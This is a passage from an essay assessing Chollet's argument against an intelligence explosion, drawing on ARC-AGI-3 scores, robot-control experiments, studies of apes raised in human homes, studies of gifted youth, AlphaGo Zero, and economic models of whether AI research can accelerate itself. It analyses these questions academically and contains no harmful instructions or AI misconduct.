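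ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to Chollet's argument because he helped design it and because it tests learning in unfamiliar environments. The player gets small games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. This is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence in 2019. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that the best model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported 62.7% for Astra.

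That score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes a game's state to the model, carries out the model's moves and manages what it can look back on. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. With another harness, which used memory features designed by OpenAI, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. This difference could give Chollet's view some support, because the same model did much better when its surroundings helped it more. However, the help came from software that managed its memory, and neither harness gave it a body.

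A system can therefore learn a good deal about an unfamiliar environment without a body or an upbringing. This result fits well with Ma and Narayanan's argument that intelligence needs grounding but not embodiment, since the model acts on the game and gets feedback. But the games are far simpler than a forest or a kitchen, and their consistent rules make them easier to learn. Astra may also have learned how to explore from people's writing about games and experiments, or from practice on similar puzzles during training.

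### Machines that move

Physical tasks should be the hardest for a system trained on text. Many engineers now take a model already trained on images and text and train it to control a robot. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) examines why some of these models control robots better than others. It measures whether scenes that a model represents similarly also go with similar movements. Robots whose models scored higher tended to succeed more often. The models' scores before any robot training also predicted later success better than their ability to answer questions about pictures did.

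This suggests that a model can learn something useful about movement before it has moved anything. It probably does not learn this mainly from words, since the trained robots often ignored their spoken or written instructions and acted on what the camera showed, and their success was related to how they represented images, not text. These are correlations, so some other quality of the better models might explain both results.

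Spinelli and Martins tested GPT-5.1 without training it on robots. When told to knock over the toy penguin, it drove into it, then backed away to see whether it had fallen. The penguin was still standing, so the model hit it again and checked again. It had no sense of touch and seems to have inferred from the picture that it was too close to see whether the penguin had fallen. When the task was to find and touch the penguin, it failed only once, when the robot got stuck against a table leg it could not feel. It also steered clumsily, often driving forward when it should first have turned to face the toy.

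The experiment resembles Chollet's story of a human brain in an octopus. GPT-5.1 coped fairly well, but it had much less to learn. It could only drive forward, reverse or turn, and the researchers told it what each command did. A newborn brain in an octopus would have to discover for itself how to move eight arms. The experiment is good evidence that general knowledge about space can transfer to a new body, but it shows very little about fine control, which people take years to develop.

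### Reasoning without bodies, or on borrowed experience

One reading of these results is that machines can reason without bodies. Another is that they inherit, through text, pictures and ratings, what people with bodies produced. Both readings can be true, though people often present them as alternatives. A woman who learned geometry from a book inherited it from Euclid, but she does her own reasoning when she solves a new problem. The second reading describes how an ability developed and does not imply that the ability belongs to someone else.

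In the narrowest form of the inheritance reading, models only recombine what people have already written. If so, they should do well on familiar questions and poorly on new problems, as many earlier models did. That view is now hard to defend, given Astra's results on unpublished mathematics problems and unfamiliar games. In a broader and much more plausible form, models have learned many facts from people, as well as how to break up a problem, test a guess and notice a mistake, and they can apply these methods to problems that nobody has solved for them.

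The broader reading fits Vygotsky and Henrich better than it fits Piaget. A language model has the speech and accumulated knowledge of a civilisation without a baby's experience of grasping and crawling. Models have succeeded at mathematics, which they should not have done if abstract thought required action in infancy in any learner. Their success is unsurprising if the requirement is a store of other people's knowledge. Piaget could still be right about children, who have to learn from far less text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. Bodily experience and responsive parents may allow a child to manage with so little. Learning from less matters under Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which takes experience into account.

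Language models are stronger evidence against Chollet's 2017 claim that intelligence depends on a particular kind of body and upbringing than against the general idea that it depends on culture. No machine has had an ordinary human childhood, with its care and affection, yet some now do things that he expected only of minds with human surroundings. But every successful language model has learned from an enormous number of human examples, and in this respect they resemble Isabelle after her rescue more than a child who is still alone.

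A model trained without any human data would help decide between the two readings. AlphaGo Zero is only a small example, because Go is one task and people supplied its rules. A better test would be a system that began without human text, pictures or ratings, explored a large and varied world, and then faced unfamiliar problems from outside that world. If it learned to solve them as well as language models do, general intelligence would not need to inherit anything from people except its design. If it also had no body, even a simulated one, the same result would count against both of Chollet's requirements.

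Failure would be harder to interpret. Mathematics took many people thousands of years to develop, so a single system might fail because it had too little time or computing power, or because it had no reason to invent numbers in its world. Even the home signers in Nicaragua did not invent counting.

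## Whether improving the brain alone could raise intelligence

Chollet argued in 2017 that intelligence needs an environment, and concluded that a better brain in the same environment would gain little. That conclusion does not follow. A fire needs oxygen, but adding wood to a campfire makes it bigger because the open air already holds more oxygen than the fire can use. In a sealed room, oxygen would be the limit and more wood would make no difference. The cases of deprived children show that intelligence needs an upbringing, but they don't show that upbringing is what limits the intelligence of someone who has had a good one.

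### How brain and environment might combine

Suppose someone could measure the quality of a brain, B, and the quality of its environment, E. What the two achieve together might equal the smaller of B and E, or it might equal the square root of B × E. Under both rules, brain and environment are each necessary, because the result is zero if either is zero. But the rules differ in how much a better brain helps. The table starts with a brain of 9 in an environment of 4.

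| Rule | At the start | Brain ten times better | Brain ten times better, environment three times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller of B and E | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Square root of B × E | 6 | 19 | 33 |

If the environment stays the same, a brain that is ten times better achieves no more under the first rule and about 3.2 times as much under the second. In the last column, the better brain also improves its surroundings, for example by building instruments. It then achieves three times as much under the first rule and about 5.5 times as much under the second.

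Chollet's factory comparison assumes the first rule, with the environment as the smaller number. He agrees that people improve their environment, but thinks a whole civilisation does this gradually and that better brains would hardly change the pace. Yudkowsky assumes something closer to the second rule, and expects a better brain to improve its environment too. In MIRI's reply, he imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He supposes that progress might speed up only 50 times, because the computers would limit their work. The square-root rule would give 32 times. He therefore accepts that bottlenecks reduce the gain but not that they cancel it, though his figure is only a guess.

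An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to lead to another at least as large, so one large gain is not enough. Suppose the square-root rule applies to AI research and the environment stays fixed. A tenfold better AI researcher then makes research 3.2 times as productive, which makes the next AI researcher 3.2 times better again. The improvements after that are 1.8 times, then 1.3 times, and so on. The AI ends up a hundred times better than it was at the start, and then progress stops. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that positive feedback does not imply runaway growth, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that AI can progress rapidly without amplifying itself. Chollet could therefore be right that no explosion will follow, even if he is wrong that a better brain would gain little.

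### Apes raised in human homes

Raising another species like a child varies the brain while keeping the upbringing similar. The psychologist Winthrop Kellogg did this in 1931. Benjamin and Bruce (1982), in *From Bottle-Fed Chimp to Bottlenose Dolphin*, guess that he got the idea from a 1927 article about the wolf girls of Midnapore. The article blamed the girls' slow progress on low intelligence. Kellogg replied that they had probably been born normal, had learned to live like wolves because their surroundings required it, and could not easily change habits formed so early. He could not put a healthy baby among wolves to prove this, so he planned to raise an animal among humans instead.

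Kellogg and his wife Luella took in Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, to live with their ten-month-old son Donald. They dressed, bathed and talked to her as they did to him. Kellogg thought that earlier attempts had failed because people played with the ape for a few hours and then put it back in a cage, so he insisted that nobody ever treat Gua as a pet.

Gua learned to use a spoon and open a door sooner than Donald, according to National Geographic's *Meet Tatu and Loulis*. The course text *Animal & Human Language* reports that the two at first scored the same on tests of mental ability, but that Donald later overtook her. Gua learned to respond to about a hundred words and phrases but never spoke any. Time's *Science* concluded that she had behaved like a child except where her body and brain prevented it. The experiment is thin evidence because it lasted only nine months and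 involved one ape and one boy, who influenced each other. Donald, for example, had begun to copy Gua's barks for food.

Keith and Cathy Hayes tried for longer with another chimpanzee, Viki, whom they raised from infancy and taught to speak. She learned four words in about six years. Mississippi State University's *Language and Communication* says that she hardly made a sound as a baby, and that a chimpanzee's vocal anatomy makes human speech almost impossible. Anatomy may not be the whole explanation, since the Fauna Foundation describes recordings in which two other chimpanzees seem to say "mama". But Viki's anatomy clearly kept her from showing some of what a chimpanzee can learn. National Geographic's *Koko the gorilla taking a selfie* (1978) reports that Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrice Gardner taught American Sign Language, learned 34 signs in 22 months.

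This supports Chollet's view that a brain needs a suitable body to show what it can do. Yet even when apes were taught to communicate in a way that suited their bodies, they progressed much less than children. In 1979, the psychologist Herbert Terrace reported that Nim, a chimpanzee he had taught to sign, often copied his teachers and did not make longer combinations as he learned more signs.

The most successful ape was Kanzi, a bonobo. Researchers were trying to teach his adoptive mother to communicate by pointing at printed symbols. She had grown up in the wild and learned very few, but the infant Kanzi picked them up without lessons. When he was eight, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for him to have practised. He carried out about 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl called Alia. But he rarely put more than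 two or three symbols together himself, whereas a child like Alia soon starts speaking in full sentences.

Herrmann and her colleagues found that toddlers outdo apes mainly on social problems. They tested far more animals, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, along with 105 children. The children were right on 74% of the social problems and the apes about half as often. But the children had grown up in families and the apes in sanctuaries, so the study did not hold upbringing constant. In 2011, Jamie Russell and colleagues gave similar tests to apes raised by people who communicated closely with them. These apes did better than other captive apes, especially at communicating, and scored close to the toddlers. Upbringing therefore probably explains part of the difference in social skills between apes and children of that age.

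Still, no ape has learned to read a story or do long division, even in an attentive human family. With a human brain, a child in the same home achieves far more than an ape, so the environment is not always the limit. Both rules in the table predict this. The smaller number is the brain for an ape in a rich human home and the environment for a healthy child alone in a forest. Neither case shows what would happen if someone improved an educated person's brain. Chollet could add that a human home suits human hands, throats and interests, so Gua's environment was less rich for her than for Donald.

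### Exceptional ability among people

Chollet argued that the most intelligent people already have ability that goes unused. He accepted that a person with an IQ of 130 is likely to do better in life than one with an IQ of 70, but saw no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact than someone with an IQ of 130. If he is right, surroundings limit what the most intelligent people achieve, as the first rule predicts.

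The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth provides some evidence against this. In 1971, the psychologist Julian Stanley began giving bright 12- and 13-year-olds the mathematics part of the SAT, a test for American university applicants. The SAT was hard enough to distinguish between children who all got full marks on school tests. Camilla Benbow, David Lubinski and their colleagues then followed them for decades. Among children in the top 1%, those in the top quarter later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter, and more of them had high incomes. On the IQ scale, the top 1% begins at about 135 and its top quarter at about 142. The researchers also followed 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, equivalent to an IQ of about 156. By the age of 38, more than 40% had a doctorate, compared with about 2% of American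 adults.

So differences in ability still go with differences in achievement well above 130. The study cannot show that ability alone is responsible, because a remarkable score at 12 can lead to faster courses, better universities and cleverer friends, so these children's environments improved along with their prospects. A doctorate is also very different from the control over one's circumstances that Chollet had in mind. His claim that such people lack "proportionally exceptional" achievement is hard to test because IQ only ranks people. A score of 160 does not mean twice as much intelligence as 80, so nobody can say what achievement would be in proportion to it.

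Yudkowsky thinks that comparisons between people are largely irrelevant because human brains are so alike. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. It also cannot have contained much complex machinery that other brains lack. If a new mental mechanism needed ten genes, each present in half the population, only one person in 1,024 would inherit all ten, so natural selection would rarely have a chance to favour the combination. Complex mechanisms must therefore be nearly universal in a species. He says that someone who knew only chimpanzees might conclude from the cleverest of them that no human could walk on the Moon.

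This argument is a good reply to anyone who infers a ceiling on intelligence from human geniuses. But if people are too similar for us to infer the limits of a better brain from them, we can't use them to estimate how much it would gain either.

### A program that made its own experience

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, exceeded the human range at Go. It started with the rules and random moves, and learned only by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. People had been improving at Go for more than 2,000 years, and recording and teaching what they learned. Yudkowsky concludes that a single system can surpass what a civilisation has worked out about a problem, and that no theorem rules out the same in reasoning or science.

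He also uses AlphaGo Zero to support his point that a learner may need little experience. This confuses the amount of experience with the time it takes to get it. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many as AlphaGo Zero did, so the program needed a great deal of experience and got it quickly. For someone worried about the pace of AI, the time matters more than the amount. But the program could learn quickly only because a computer can play Go much faster than people can.

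Go also has the advantage that a computer can simulate it perfectly, since a game inside a computer is a real game of Go and the rules settle who has won. The program played against itself, so every improvement immediately gave it a harder opponent. In the terms of the table, a better brain automatically produced a better environment. Some other problems are similar, such as writing a program to pass a fixed set of tests or finding a proof that a computer can check. To learn medicine in the same way, a system would need a simulated patient, and any mistake in the simulation would lead it to learn incorrect medicine.

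### AI that speeds up AI research

Chollet agreed that people would use AI to build better AI, but he expected progress to stay roughly linear. There is now some data on how strong this feedback is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how engineers went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to letting agents edit whole files. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from close to nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. The spending shows how much AI the researchers used, but not how much it helped them.

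Output is harder to measure. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but extra lines are not always progress. The Decoder describes a stricter test by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Volunteers had competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the record further, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help people pick apples, since critics say that agents find only the low-hanging fruit. If the critics are right, agents should do worst on problems where people have already found the easy improvements, as they had here.

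Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no more researchers or computers. They multiply three quantities:

(efficiency gained from research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power a company needs to train a model of a given ability. If the product is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller improvement, as in the example where the gains stopped at a hundredfold.

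They put the first quantity at 1, because efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. They put the third at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. To sustain an acceleration, the second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was doubtful. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold over those 16 points. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, so the feedback was not yet strong enough.

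The fourfold figure comes from people judging their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. If so, the true value is even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest models may well be adding more per point than earlier ones. Two of these researchers wrote in an informal note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

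Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is less confident that the feedback is too weak. His model distinguishes between the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it produces with each unit of computing power. The slower of the two limits progress, because the same computers have to cover more tasks if only the share grows, and people still have to do the remaining tasks if only the output grows. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of the total research effort so far has to more than double both the research work that existing computers can supply and the most research that would be possible with unlimited computing power. This upper limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. Taking 1 as the threshold, Tadepalli puts the growth of the limit at 3.45, which is probably fast enough, but the growth of the computers'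 work at only 1.07, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations across the uncertain inputs, a self-sustaining acceleration occurs 49% of the time. The model leaves out the computing power that companies need for training and experiments, so a shortage of computing power for either could prevent an acceleration that the model predicts.

### Bottlenecks outside the brain

The best reply on Chollet's side is that thinking is only one stage of most work, and the other stages take time however clever the thinker is. Suppose a company spends two years designing a drug and eight testing it on patients. Designing the drug instantly would only shorten the work from ten years to eight. But about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so a designer who chose better candidates would need far fewer trials, though each would take as long as before.

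AI research also has a slow stage, because researchers have to test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing power for training, and a model's capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing unless computing power also increases.

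Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for such a bottleneck in data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They estimated how easily computing power and research staff can replace each other, on a scale where 0 corresponds to the first rule in the table and 1 to a rule like the second. If research depends on the total amount of computing power, the estimate is 2.58, which suggests that better researchers could largely make up for a lack of computers. If it depends on the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The same data therefore support either side, depending on what research needs. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much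 computing power for research as for training.

Crivello, an entrepreneur who says AI is outside his expertise, agrees with Chollet that circumstances limit most people, but argues in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* that brains are the limit at the frontier. He points out that AI companies offer the best researchers pay packages in the millions. The same companies also spend heavily on computers, so top researchers and computers must both be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues reason that if a company spends its money sensibly, an input's share of the budget shows roughly how much a little more of it would help. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If that share stayed constant, ten times as much research labour would make research about 2.2 times as productive, which is a smaller gain than the square-root rule gives.

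Other bottlenecks are social. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote. A cleverer AI might design a better data centre, but local residents could still reject it.

Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents work around bottlenecks, and that the world economy would otherwise have run out of wheat in 1200. He is right that few bottlenecks are permanent, but the economy took centuries to get around many of them and still grows by only a few percent a year. Chollet could therefore accept the example and argue that the delays are what matter. Yudkowsky would answer that much of the delay came from people thinking slowly and coordinating badly. He cites a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online. The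 match shows that one excellent mind can be better than many ordinary ones, but chess doesn't involve outside delays such as clinical trials or planning permission.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with parts of both views. Like Chollet, he thinks that high intelligence alone seldom gives a person much influence, and he cites the sad life of the child prodigy William James Sidis. He also thinks that a large, fast simulated population of average people would speed up science. But he disagrees with Chollet that progress is linear. He thinks it has been accelerating because scientists use their results to build better tools. Quantum physics, for example, led to better computers, which then helped physicists. He expects this to continue mainly through tools, without the need to simulate a genius. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, make a related distinction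 between an individual's intelligence and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of technology. If techne is what has been accelerating, Chollet was right about where most of people's power comes from but wrong to infer that it can grow only slowly.
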